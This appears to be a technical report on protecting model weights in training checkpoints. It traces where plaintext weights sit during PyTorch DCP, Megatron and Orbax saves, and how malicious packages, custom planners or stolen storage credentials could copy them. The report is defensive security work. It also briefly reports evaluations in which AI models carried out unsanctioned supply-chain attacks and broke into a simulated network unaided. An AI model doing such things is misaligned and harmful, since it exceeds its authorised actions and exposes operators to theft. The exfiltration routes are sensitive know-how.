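# Saving and Loading Training Checkpoints Without Exposing Plaintext Model Weights

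## What a training checkpoint contains and why it exposes the weights

A training checkpoint is a saved copy of a machine-learning model's state partway through training. Engineers can use it to resume an interrupted training run or to extract a usable model. Its most valuable part is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a company that keeps its models closed has to guard both its checkpoints and the finished model.

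A large language model's weights are billions or trillions of numbers arranged in big matrices. RAND (2024), a research organization that studied how to protect weights from theft, lists only two other things a thief needs to use them: computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. A checkpoint usually supplies much of the architecture too, because it records each matrix's name and shape next to the numbers. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, adds that a thief can remove the developer's safety training.

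### Training steps and optimizer state

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions on a batch of data. The backward pass then computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the error. An algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights.

Most large runs use an optimizer from the Adam family, which keeps two extra numbers for every weight. For a weight $w$ with gradient $g$, and leaving out a correction that matters mainly in the first steps, Adam computes

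$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m$ (the momentum) is a running average of recent gradients and $v$ (the variance) is a running average of their squares. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly those averages change, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Together, $m$ and $v$ are the optimizer state. Restarting without them would change the steps the run takes, so *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026), a study of checkpointing for language models, counts them as essential to a restart.

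A checkpoint usually contains a second copy of the weights. In mixed-precision training, the forward and backward passes use 16-bit weights, which take half the memory of 32-bit weights and allow faster arithmetic. But in BF16, a common 16-bit format, a change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight is lost to rounding, and many updates are that small. So the optimizer applies its updates to a 32-bit "master" copy and derives the 16-bit working copy from it.

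For a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights), this layout gives the following sizes:

| Part of the state | Bytes per parameter | Size at 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam momentum, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam variance, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 14 | 980 GB |

Published figures fit this well. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, gives 912 GB for the 70-billion-parameter checkpoint in its storage test. The benchmark's gigabytes are binary ones, which are about 7% larger than decimal ones, so 912 of them come to roughly 980 decimal GB. The units can be checked against a sample log in *MLPerf Storage*, a guide from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where the benchmark saves its "105 GB" checkpoint in 19.63 seconds at 5.34 GiB per second, or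 about 105 GiB in total.

Layouts differ. Some runs keep the moments at lower precision or use another optimizer, and Dell's *Storage performance* reports a 1.1 TB checkpoint for Llama 2 70B, closer to 16 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint also holds a small amount of other data: random-number generator state, configuration, and Python objects that track the run's progress. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Maurya and colleagues found 13 GB of 16-bit parameters, 82 GB of 32-bit optimizer data, and about 40 MB of everything else.

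Training software commonly stores the master weights under "optimizer", so a developer who encrypted only the files labeled as model parameters would leave a complete, higher-precision copy of the weights in plaintext. MLCommons, for example, attributes 90 GB of its 105 GB checkpoint to optimizer state, which matches the 12/14 share expected when the master weights are counted there. A thief could run the model with only the 140 GB of working weights from the 980 GB checkpoint, and could shrink them further by rounding.

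### Why long runs save so many copies

A state of 980 GB does not fit in the memory of one GPU, the most common kind of accelerator (a chip specialized for the arithmetic of training). Training therefore runs as many cooperating processes. Each process has a number, called its rank, and usually drives one accelerator. The part of the model state that a process holds or writes is its shard. Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work. They can assign consecutive layers to different ranks (pipeline parallelism), split a single layer across ranks (tensor parallelism), or give different batches of data to copies of the model (data parallelism) and divide up the state that those copies would otherwise duplicate. MLCommons uses 64 processes for its 70-billion-parameter test, so each shard is about 15 GB, including a little over 2 GB of working weights.

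Normally, none of these ranks can begin the next step until all have contributed to the current one, so one broken component stalls the entire job. MLCommons, drawing on Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, reports 419 failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, or nearly eight a day. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (2025) describes how, after a failure, all GPUs load the latest checkpoint and redo the work done since it was saved.

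Saving more often reduces the work lost in a failure but takes more time. MLCommons starts from a rule of thumb that a failure should lose no more than 5% of the progress made between failures, which means saving about 20 checkpoints per expected failure. That works out to one checkpoint every 9.3 minutes for 16,000 accelerators and one every 1.5 minutes for 100,000. These are modeled targets, and actual schedules vary. *Checkmate* (2025) estimates that training Llama 3 405B would waste over 300,000 GPU-hours, worth $3.3 million, even at the best checkpoint frequency for conventional methods.

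Recovering from failures is only one reason to save checkpoints. Training error sometimes jumps suddenly, which is called a loss spike. Maurya and colleagues describe rolling back to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the run as the most viable fix, which requires keeping some older copies. SNIA (2026), a storage industry association, also lists pausing and resuming, fine-tuning and reuse. SNIA's *AI Storage The Critical Role of Storage in Optimizing AI Training Workloads* adds debugging and evaluation. For instance, researchers may want to test a model every few days as it trains. After training, developers export the model for deployment, typically by keeping the weights and discarding the optimizer state.

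A long training run can leave many copies of the weights from different stages, and different teams have legitimate reasons to open them. RAND mentions leftover training checkpoints as an example of copies that survive by accident, without anyone guarding them or even knowing they exist.

### Where the exposure comes from

During ordinary training steps, the weights can stay in the accelerators' own memory, and the data that ranks exchange travels over dedicated links between chips and servers. To save a checkpoint, however, each rank copies its shard into host memory, the ordinary memory of the server that houses the accelerators. There, Python code collects the pieces into a state dict, a dictionary that maps parameter names to tensors (arrays of numbers) in PyTorch, an open-source library used for much of AI training. Other code turns this dictionary into a stream of bytes, which storage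 software sends to disks, usually over a network. Loading reverses these steps.

All of this is general-purpose software, written for speed and flexibility. By default it handles weights in plaintext (unencrypted), so any code with access to the relevant memory or file can read them. It also routinely moves them in bulk. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports that one storage system saved a checkpoint of a simulated 1.25-trillion-parameter model from 1,024 accelerators in 17.74 seconds. Such a transfer would look alarming almost anywhere else in a company's network, but it is normal when saving a checkpoint.

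Weights can leak even without checkpointing. In a standard setup, the Python process that drives a rank can copy that rank's accelerator memory at any time. Checkpointing increases the exposure because it puts plaintext in host memory and in files, where other programs can get at it, and collects in one storage system the shards that training had spread across hundreds or thousands of chips. Encrypting only the files, or locking down only the trainer, would therefore leave part of the problem in place.

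### Research code and the trusted code base

The trusted code base is all the code that could leak the weights if it were malicious or an attacker exploited it. Code belongs to it because of what the code can do, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust it. For example, a plotting library that runs in the same process as the trainer and can read the trainer's memory is part of the trusted code base, even though nobody chose to trust it with the weights.

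In most training setups, that includes a lot of research code, which is frequently changed, lightly reviewed Python written by researchers or AI agents, and the third-party packages it imports. This code is "untrusted" because even code written in good faith can contain a flaw that gives an attacker control. In December 2023, for example, researchers disclosed a vulnerability in Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library that let an attacker run code remotely. RAND lists this among several such cases.

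A package can also become malicious without any change to the research code that imports it. Attackers once replaced torchtriton, a dependency of PyTorch's prerelease builds, with a malicious package of the same name that extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. RAND warns that PyTorch and CUDA (Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs) can have "sprawling dependencies", which gives an attacker many packages to target.

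AI-written code can have ordinary bugs, but the model that wrote it may also have aims that its operators did not intend. In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These simulations do not show that AI-written code is leaking weights anywhere, but they are a reason not to let such code run next to plaintext weights after only a quick review.

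RAND already recommends at the third of its five security levels that code with access to the weights should offer only simple forms of access and use as little external code as possible. This is hard to apply to training code because researchers change it daily and would lose a lot of time if each edit needed a security audit. A more promising approach is to shrink the part of the system that handles plaintext weights, so that researchers can keep changing the rest quickly.

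### The attackers

How much protection the weights need depends on who might attack. RAND's 2024 report set out the scale of security levels that much of the field now uses. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL3 is meant for criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 could plausibly stop most of the highest-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. RAND judged at the time that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Some of the experts it interviewed thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

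The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and security specialists, has since begun turning the top level into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is its first draft, released as version 0.1 in March. The draft's main adversary is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Such an attacker could plant an employee, compromise a software supplier, or use flaws that no one else has found, so it would be unwise to assume that all of a company's research code will stay free of malicious changes. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier companies were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3.

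Capable attackers may also be AI systems. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into a hardened simulated network without human help in every completed run. Their safeguards were off, however, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave them a head start.

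The draft standard would confine plaintext weights to Weight Enclaves, isolated network zones that run only tested and cryptographically signed code. It would ban interactive coding there and send AI-generated experiments to confined machines outside. Training needs the weights, so it would stay inside, along with the code that saves and loads checkpoints. The company would then have to vet every library that code uses thoroughly enough to withstand the attacker described above.

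### What an attacker can take

It helps to separate three assets, because a measure that protects one of them may do nothing for the others.

During training, the current weights are in accelerator memory throughout and also in host memory during a save or load. They have to be in plaintext wherever the chips compute with them. Memory is not automatically private. LeftoverLocals, a GPU vulnerability that researchers disclosed in January 2024, let one process read data that another process on the same machine had left in GPU memory, potentially including weights.

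Stored checkpoints outlast the processes that wrote them, and often the training run too. This gives an attacker plenty of time to look for them, in backups and test systems as well as in the main store. RAND cites Uber, where attackers exploited backups of user databases in a less secure environment outside production. An old checkpoint can still be worth stealing, since one from late in training probably has most of the final model's abilities.

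Access to stored checkpoints depends on credentials and keys. A credential lets its holder retrieve a file from a storage system, and a key decrypts the file if it is encrypted. Several experts told RAND that even organizations with layered defenses may give certain staff emergency access to all the relevant encryption keys, and that some of the departments with this access are easier to attack than the security team. Keys are especially hard to protect because they are small. A typical 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so a thief can send it out through a channel far too narrow for 140 GB of weights, then use it to decrypt any checkpoint encrypted with that key that they have already copied or copy later.

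## How a distributed save moves weights from accelerators to storage

PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint (DCP) saves and loads a model from many ranks at once. Frontier companies may run their own software for this, but it has to do much the same work, and DCP's code is public. PyTorch's reference documentation, *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), describes saves in which every rank writes its own shard, producing at least one file per rank.

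An older method gathers the whole model on one rank, which then writes it to storage. Pasqualin, Zhang and colleagues call this method straightforward but slow in *Optimizing Checkpointing Efficiency with PyTorch DCP*. Avoiding it also improves security slightly, because no single process has to hold the complete weights. But at almost every step, researchers can supply some of the code that handles each shard.

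### The steps of one save

In a synchronous save, training stops until the checkpoint is in storage. The training script calls DCP's `save` function, which performs the steps below. They all run in the trainer, the Python process that drives a rank. One rank, normally rank 0, also acts as coordinator.

| Step | Ranks | What the code handles | Part a researcher can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| `state_dict()` collects the state | All | Plaintext tensors in accelerator memory | Stateful object |
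| Each rank makes a local plan | All | Names and shapes, with access to the plaintext tensors | SavePlanner |
| The coordinator merges the plans | Coordinator | Names, shapes and file names | SavePlanner, StorageWriter |
| `resolve_data` returns each tensor | All | Plaintext tensor | SavePlanner |
| The tensor moves to host memory | All | Plaintext tensor | StorageWriter |
| Serialization turns it into bytes | All | Plaintext bytes | StorageWriter |
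| `write_data` fills the `.distcp` files | All | Plaintext bytes | StorageWriter |
| `finish` writes the `.metadata` file | Coordinator | Names, shapes and file positions | StorageWriter |

The last column covers only the official extension points. Any other package in the trainer's process could still read the tensors, for instance by overwriting DCP's functions, so vetting only the extension classes would not stop a malicious package from reading them.

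### Collecting the state and planning the writes

The training script passes `save` a dictionary. Some of its entries are Stateful objects, which have a `state_dict` method that returns their contents and a `load_state_dict` method that restores them. DCP calls `state_dict` on each Stateful object.

Researchers often write their own `state_dict` methods. In their tutorial *Asynchronous Saving with Distributed Checkpoint (DCP)*, Pasqualin, Zhang and colleagues wrap the model and optimizer in a small class called AppState, whose `state_dict` method fetches the state of both. Such wrappers are useful partly because PyTorch's optimizers number their parameters instead of naming them, and the numbers can clash when different ranks hold different layers.

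Building the state dict normally makes no new copy of the weights, because its entries point to tensors already in accelerator memory. But it gives whoever wrote the state-dict method a labeled reference to every tensor on the rank, which is much easier to use than a raw dump of accelerator memory.

Next, the planner on each rank lists what that rank will write. Each item gives a tensor's name, shape and number format, and the slice that the rank holds. The default planner leaves unsharded values to the coordinator. Every rank sends its list, or plan, to the coordinator, which removes duplicates, sets the file names and sends each rank its final plan.

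By default, these plans contain no weights, but a custom planner could add them. Each plan has a `planner_data` field that accepts any Python object, and one of PyTorch's documented examples uses it to gather extra data from every rank into the checkpoint's metadata. Weights placed in this field would travel to the coordinator and end up in the `.metadata` file, where people are unlikely to expect them. Treating planning traffic as harmless is therefore unsafe without knowing which planner is running.

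### From tensor to file

The storage writer's `write_data` method then calls `resolve_data` on the planner for each item in the plan. The planner looks up the item's value in the state dict and can transform it before returning it.

PyTorch encourages developers to customize the save planner and supplies examples. FP16Planner's `resolve_data` method receives each original tensor and returns a 16-bit version. RenamePlanner adds a prefix to every name by rebuilding the whole dictionary, values included, before planning starts. Renaming requires only the names, so a narrower interface could have allowed it without giving the planner access to the tensors.

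Both examples are harmless, but a planner that also sent each tensor over a network connection would fit the same interface. The standard file writer checks little beyond whether it gets a tensor back. Extra reads would not look unusual either, because PyTorch lets storage writers call `resolve_data` as often as they need.

In a synchronous save, `resolve_data` usually runs while the tensor is still on the accelerator, and the storage writer then copies the tensor to host memory. This makes `resolve_data` the planner's last documented extension point before plaintext reaches host memory.

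By the time PyTorch's standard file writer finishes a file, host memory holds roughly the rank's whole shard, or about 15 GB in the 70-billion-parameter example with 64 ranks. In *Source code for torch.distributed.checkpoint.filesystem*, each writing thread copies only about 10 MB ahead of what it has written, or one tensor if that tensor is larger. But the same function also puts every copied tensor into a dictionary and keeps it until the file is complete. It does this for every format, although only safetensors, an alternative format that holds just tensor data and a small header, needs the dictionary. Other releases may behave differently, so a company that relies on the 10 MB limit should check the version it runs.

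By default, PyTorch's `torch.save` then serializes each tensor into a stream of bytes. The file writer has an experimental hook that lets developers transform this stream, for instance by encrypting it. If they don't use the hook, the writer puts the plaintext bytes straight into a file with a name like `__5_0.distcp`, the first file from rank 5. The writer then makes a system call to flush the file to disk.

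Finally, each rank reports where it put its data, and the coordinator's `finish` method combines these reports into a single index. It saves the index with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, which creates risks when another program reads the index. The method writes to a temporary file first and then renames it to `.metadata`, so the presence of `.metadata` marks the checkpoint as complete.

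The index lists every tensor's name and shape, and the file and byte range that hold each piece. It normally contains no weights, but a thief who can read the storage system could use it to pick out only the working weights.

A save that crashes before `finish` leaves `.distcp` files that have no index but still hold plaintext weights. Tools that look for complete checkpoints may skip these files, and so might a cleanup script. Without the index, a thief would have more work to do, but could still recover much of the content because each tensor in the standard format is stored with its shape and data type.

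### Staging and asynchronous saves

Synchronous saves waste a lot of accelerator time. Pasqualin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 64 GPUs and saved every 100 steps. Each set of 100 steps took about 270 seconds, and each save stopped training for nearly 50 more. Writing to storage usually accounts for most of the wait. They estimate that copying to host memory takes a few seconds for modern models, while writing to storage takes tens to hundreds of seconds.

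An asynchronous save with DCP's `async_save` function pauses training only while it collects the state dict and copies it to host memory, which is called staging. A background thread then plans and writes the checkpoint while training continues. In the same test, this cut the pause to less than half a second, but training also lost about 2.2 seconds over the next ten steps because Python's global interpreter lock lets only one thread run Python code at a time.

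DCP needs a separate copy because an optimizer update could change the live tensors while the writer was reading them, leaving a checkpoint that mixes weights from two different steps. A second copy on the accelerators would be quicker to make, but Maurya and colleagues point out that GPUs typically lack the spare memory for one. They also explain that staging is slow because the link from a GPU to host memory is orders of magnitude slower than the GPU's own memory, and the GPUs in a server usually have to share it.

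Staging comes after `state_dict()` and before planning, so the planner and storage writer work on the staged copy. `resolve_data` therefore reads the same values from host memory instead of the accelerator. Staging also adds a fourth replaceable part, the AsyncStager, which receives the entire state dict and returns the copy. Its main requirement is that later training updates must not change that copy. A storage writer can also act as the stager, so a developer who replaces only the storage writer may be taking over both jobs.

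When several ranks hold identical copies of the same weights, every participating rank stages its copy before the coordinator removes duplicates during planning. Host memory can then contain several plaintext copies of weights that DCP will write only once. Developers can avoid some of this duplication by keeping redundant ranks out of the save, which PyTorch already requires for one of its hybrid sharding modes.

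Training can even continue during the copy, because the forward and backward passes read the weights without changing them. The copy only has to finish before the optimizer's next update. DCP's DefaultStager class overlaps staging with training using a background thread. In a prototype of this approach, Pasqualin and colleagues reduced the staging pause to 0.06 seconds and the total overhead to under half a second.

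These improvements shorten the interruption to training, but not necessarily the time that plaintext spends in host memory. In tests by Google and PyTorch on Llama 3 405B with 432 GPUs, caching the plans, using faster staging memory and moving the writing into a separate process cut the overhead of an asynchronous save from 18.5 seconds to 1.5. The full save went from about 126 seconds to 135, and the staged copy has to stay in memory for most of that time. For a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, MLCommons models a save every 9.3 minutes. If each save also took 135 seconds there, host memory would hold a staged copy about a quarter of the time.

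### Pinned and shared memory

Two options for faster staging affect who can read the copy and for how long.

The operating system can normally move the contents of host memory or swap them to disk, but it leaves pinned memory in place so the GPU can read and write it directly. *Pinned memory* (ezyang, 2026), a post on PyTorch's developer blog, reports that pinning typically makes transfers two to three times faster over PCIe, the usual link between a GPU and its host. Copies to ordinary memory pass through an intermediate buffer inside the GPU driver, which is one more place where plaintext briefly appears. Pinning avoids that buffer and keeps the staged weights out of any swap file on disk.

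The drawback is that pinned buffers tend to stay in memory after a save, because pinning takes time and software usually reuses a buffer instead of pinning a new one. According to the tutorial by Pasqualin and colleagues, DCP releases ordinary staging buffers as soon as a save finishes but keeps a pinned buffer between saves. DefaultStager also caches its buffers until the training script calls its `close` method. Weights from the latest save can then stay in host memory continuously, instead of for a quarter of the time. A company could overwrite the buffer after every save, but the stager's documented options include no setting for that.

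Deleting a pinned tensor in Python does not necessarily remove the data. ezyang shows that after a script deletes a 256 MiB pinned tensor, PyTorch's memory allocator still holds all 256 MiB and releases it only on an explicit request. The allocator keeps the block for reuse, which doesn't require erasing it, so the old weights probably remain readable to other code in the trainer until something overwrites them. DCP instead pins ordinary memory for its own staging buffers and explicitly unpins it later. A researcher who writes a custom stager could easily miss this difference.

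If DCP stages the weights in shared memory, which more than one process can use, a separate writer process can read them without making another copy. The permissions on the shared region determine whether other processes can open it as well.

`async_save` stages to memory that is neither pinned nor shared when called without a stager or storage writer, but a script that creates a `DefaultStager` with its standard settings gets pinned, shared memory.

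### Megatron Core and Orbax

The recommended checkpoint format in Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, is `torch_dist`, which uses DCP to write the tensors. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Distributed Checkpoint User Guide*, PyTorch's own loading methods can read the result. Developers wrap each local tensor in an object that records its place in the full matrix. They can also supply functions, called tensor factories, that transform a tensor during the save, so user code handles plaintext values here as well. Rank 0 writes the data that all ranks share to `common.pt`, and `metadata.json` records the format.

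For asynchronous saves, Megatron Core plans before staging. NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.strategies.filesystem_async* describes a file writer that starts from a save plan and uses the planner to fetch the tensors listed in it. The writer arranges for these tensors to be copied to host memory, and a background process writes the copy to storage. This order seems better for security because the plan already specifies what each rank will write, so duplicates do not need to reach host memory.

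NVIDIA is moving this work into a separate package called the Resiliency Extension. NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package* lists the new version as the default from Megatron Core 0.17. The extension's *Usage guide* describes a writer process that keeps running between saves and has its own CUDA context, or session with the GPU. NVIDIA presents asynchronous saving as a way to improve performance. Running the writer as a separate process does not by itself prevent research code from accessing the weights.

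Orbax is a checkpointing library for JAX, a Google framework that many developers use instead of PyTorch. Like DCP's, its asynchronous saves begin with staging. Orbax's *Asynchronous Checkpointing* describes this step as a copy from accelerator to host memory that blocks training, for the same reason as in PyTorch. Orbax makes a new copy even of arrays already in host memory. A background thread then waits for the writes to finish. Orbax uses TensorStore, a library for storing large arrays, according to its *Maximizing Performance* page.

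Orbax lets a developer supply a function that chooses the number format for each array, then does the conversion itself (*ocp.v1.options module*). The function only has to return a setting, so it is easier to review than a planner that rewrites every tensor, like DCP's FP16Planner example. But it still runs in the process that holds the arrays, so this design protects against mistakes better than against malicious code.

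### Every plaintext copy in one save

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model trains on 64 accelerators, eight to a server, with no duplicate weights across ranks. It saves asynchronously with DCP to an ordinary file system. Near the end of the write, up to four full-size plaintext copies can exist at once:

- the live state in accelerator memory, which training keeps updating;
- the staged copy in host memory, about 122 GB per server;
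- the operating system's file cache, where Linux keeps recently written data if a server has memory to spare;
- the `.distcp` files in storage.

At 980 GB each, these come to about 3.9 TB. Small pieces also pass through the GPU driver and the serialization code on the way.

A script that starts a second save before the first has finished needs another set of staging buffers, which is one reason Pasqualin and colleagues recommend running one save at a time. Local checkpointing, in which each server saves to its own disk or to a disk simulated in memory, adds another set of files. It shortened the full save in the test by Google and PyTorch from about 135 seconds to 47, but it leaves plaintext files on the training servers. It also doesn't remove duplicates, so the files are larger, and the job still needs occasional backups to central storage.

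Of the four copies, encrypting the `.distcp` files would protect only the last. It would also protect the file cache if the encryption happens before the bytes reach the operating system. The table lists each place where plaintext can appear during one DCP save on a server without hardware memory protection. The last column omits administrators with full control of the server because they can generally read everything in its host memory and local files.

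| Where plaintext appears | How much | How long it lasts | Code able to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The rank's full state | The whole run | The trainer with every package it imports; the GPU driver |
| Output of a planner that converts tensors | One or a few tensors, or more if the writer keeps them | Until the writer releases them | The process that runs the planner, with every package it imports |
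| GPU driver's intermediate buffer, for copies to unpinned memory | Small pieces | Moments | The GPU driver and operating system; possibly the trainer |
| File writer's host copy, in a synchronous save | Up to the rank's full shard | Until the file is complete | The trainer with every package it imports; the operating system |
| Staged copy, in an asynchronous save | The rank's full state, including duplicates | Until the write finishes, or until the stager closes if it keeps its buffers | The trainer with every package it imports; the writer process, if there is one; other processes that can open a shared region |
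| Serialized bytes on their way to a file | Part of a tensor | Moments | The process that writes the file, including any extension that transforms the stream |
| Operating system's file cache | Up to everything recently written | Until the system reuses the memory | The operating system; any program with permission to read the file |
| `.distcp` files | The whole checkpoint, across all files | Until someone deletes them and any backups | Any program with permission to read them; the storage system's software |
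| Plans and the `.metadata` file | No weights by default, but whatever a custom planner adds | Plans: during the save, or longer if cached; file: until someone deletes it | The planner and the coordinator's trainer; any program with permission to read the file |

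## Storage clients, credentials and network limits

After DCP serializes a tensor, a storage client library sends the bytes to the company's checkpoint storage. The client usually runs inside the trainer, so it handles plaintext weights. It also needs a storage credential, and a thief who gets that credential can often read much more than the current checkpoint.

### Where the bytes go

PyTorch's file writer reaches storage through a short list of functions that open a stream, check whether a file exists, rename it, delete it and so on. To support a new kind of storage, a developer can supply new versions of these functions and leave most of DCP alone. There are four common destinations:

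- A local path, which can be a disk in the server or a network file system that looks like one. The operating system handles the transfer.
- fsspec, a Python library that makes many kinds of storage look like ordinary files. PyTorch includes a writer for it, as PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.checkpoint.fsspec* shows.
- A connector for one object store. An object store keeps files as named objects in containers called buckets, and programs reach it through web requests. Amazon S3 is the best-known example, and AWS's *Amazon S3 Connector for PyTorch now supports Distributed Checkpoint* (2024) announced DCP support for Amazon's own connector.
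- NVIDIA's Multi-Storage Client (MSC), which covers file systems and several companies' object stores.

fsspec chooses which code to run from the start of the address. NVIDIA notes that installing MSC automatically registers `msc://` addresses with fsspec, so installing a package can be enough to add code that handles checkpoints. A malicious package could register itself in the same way and wait for a script to save to its kind of address.

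### The path through Amazon's connector

Amazon's connector reuses most of DCP. Its storage writer inherits from PyTorch's file writer and swaps in a different file-system object underneath, according to AWS's *Source code for s3torchconnector.dcp.s3_file_system*. A save then goes as follows:

1. PyTorch's writer calls `create_stream` with an address such as `s3://my-bucket/run/__5_0.distcp`.
2. The connector splits the address into a bucket and an object name, then calls `put_object` to open an upload.
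3. `torch.save` writes the tensor's plaintext bytes into the upload.
4. A compiled client, which comes in a separate package, sends them to S3.
5. When every rank has finished, the coordinator uploads a temporary index. The connector imitates PyTorch's renaming step by copying this object to `.metadata` and deleting the original.

All of this code runs in the trainer, along with a third-party library that retries failed deletions. One client object handles uploads, downloads, copies and deletions. It takes the bucket name from each address it receives, so any code that obtains the client can try to access other buckets too.

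### The path through NVIDIA's client

A Megatron user turns MSC on with a command-line flag and gives an address such as `msc://my-profile/checkpoints`. The profile is an entry in a configuration file that names the storage service, the bucket and, optionally, the credentials.

NVIDIA's asynchronous writer passes MSC's `open` function to its writing code instead of Python's built-in `open`. Threads or forked processes call MSC's function once per file and write the serialized tensors to the stream it returns. A forked process starts as a copy of its parent, including its environment variables, so it has the same credentials.

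MSC uses boto3, AWS's general Python library, to access S3. NVIDIA's *Source code for multistorageclient.providers.s3* shows that MSC sends files of up to 512 MB in one request and larger files in 256 MB parts. The code also imports botocore, which boto3 is built on, and OpenTelemetry, a library for collecting performance data. MSC attaches each object's bucket, name and size to that data. If the company collects it, the monitoring system will hold a fairly complete record of the checkpoints' names, locations and sizes, but no weights.

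MSC's configuration file deserves as much protection as its code. NVIDIA's *Configuration Reference* describes a path-mapping option that can redirect everything addressed to an S3 bucket to a Google bucket, with no change to the training script. The file can also name any Python class as a storage provider, and MSC will run it. Someone who can change this file, or the environment variable that points to it, could therefore redirect plaintext checkpoints without changing any code that reviewers usually check.

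Loading a checkpoint through MSC can leave another plaintext copy in a local cache. NVIDIA's *Multi-Storage Client (MSC) Integration* recommends this cache for checkpoint loading, and its example sets aside 500 GB under `/tmp`. The 70-billion-parameter model has about 122 GB of state per server, so a cache of that size can hold one server's share of four checkpoints.

### Where the credentials sit

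Neither client requires credentials in the training script. Boto3 uses the first credentials it finds, and the main places it searches are, in order, values passed in by the script, environment variables, files in the user's home directory, and the instance metadata service.

| Location | How it works | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | The job's launcher sets them before Python starts | All code in the process, and any child process that inherits them |
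| Credentials file | Boto3 reads it from the home directory | Any process running as that user |
| Instance metadata service | A cloud server requests temporary credentials from a special local address | Any process on the server that can reach the address |
| Mounted token | The cluster software puts an identity token in a file, and boto3 exchanges it for temporary credentials | Any process that can read the file |

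Common advice on credentials mostly aims to keep keys out of shared source code. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.utils.object_store.s3_object_store* warns developers never to hard-code keys and recommends configuration files or environment variables instead. Red Hat's *Creating an S3 client* shows notebook code that reads the keys from environment variables. However, a malicious package running in the same process can easily read those variables too.

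Such a package can create its own S3 client with no arguments, and boto3 will find the trainer's credentials for it. Operating systems grant permissions to users and processes, and Python has no reliable way to deny one imported package what another can reach. With mounted tokens, boto3 also keeps the temporary credentials in memory and refreshes them when needed, so their short lifetime does little to stop code that is still running in the trainer.

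NVIDIA recommends leaving credentials out of MSC's configuration and letting the storage library find them. This is safer than keeping a permanent key in a file, because cloud services can replace temporary credentials automatically. But every other package can use the same default search to find those credentials. MSC also creates a profile with default credentials for any `s3://` address it receives, so naming a bucket in a profile doesn't limit code that uses the client to that bucket.

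### One credential for every checkpoint

Documentation for training jobs tends to suggest broad permissions. Aion, a cloud vendor, tells customers that their training script needs permission to upload and download objects in their bucket. NVIDIA's Megatron example saves and loads through a single profile. If a company keeps all its checkpoints in one bucket and grants a job permission for the whole bucket, the job can read every checkpoint of every model there. If the cluster also gives all jobs the same role (a named set of permissions), a small evaluation job on one GPU could download the company's best model.

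The training library can make model weights easier to steal. OLMo-core, the open library behind the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, has functions that list a bucket's contents and fetch any range of bytes from an object. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.distributed.checkpoint* includes another that turns a sharded checkpoint in remote storage into a single local file. These functions are useful for research, but a thief with the right credential could also use them to copy the weights while writing very little code.

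In March 2026, attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM, a widely used package for calling language models, on Python's main package index. The releases sent the attackers cloud credentials, SSH keys and environment variables from the machines that installed them. One release also installed a startup file, so its code could run whenever Python started, even in a program that never imported LiteLLM. On a server with access to a checkpoint bucket, code like this could steal the bucket's credentials without accessing the trainer's memory.

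### Three kinds of encryption

A company can truthfully describe its checkpoints as encrypted "in transit and at rest" while any job with read permission still receives plaintext.

| Kind | Who still sees plaintext | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Transport encryption, usually TLS | The trainer and the storage service | Someone tapping the network between them |
| Server-side encryption | The trainer, the storage service, and any caller with permission to read the object | Someone who steals disks from the storage service |
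| Client-side encryption | The process that encrypts, and anyone with the key | Someone with a storage credential, or an administrator of the storage service, who lacks the key |

Transport encryption can depend on one setting, such as the environment variable in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.io* that makes the S3 client connect without it. Network file systems also often send data unencrypted unless an administrator configures encryption.

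With server-side encryption, the storage service encrypts each object when it arrives and decrypts it for every permitted download. Anyone who steals a credential with read permission can therefore download plaintext. The company can keep the encryption key in a separate key-management service, so that a caller needs permission to use the key as well as to read the object. This helps if different roles hold the two permissions, but a training job that restores its own checkpoints will normally have both.

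Only client-side encryption keeps plaintext from the storage service, and even then the trainer has the plaintext before encrypting it.

### Narrower permissions

A trainer uses checkpoint storage mostly for saving, so it could run with a write-only role that can upload checkpoints but not download them. An attacker who stole that role's credential could not use it to read old checkpoints.

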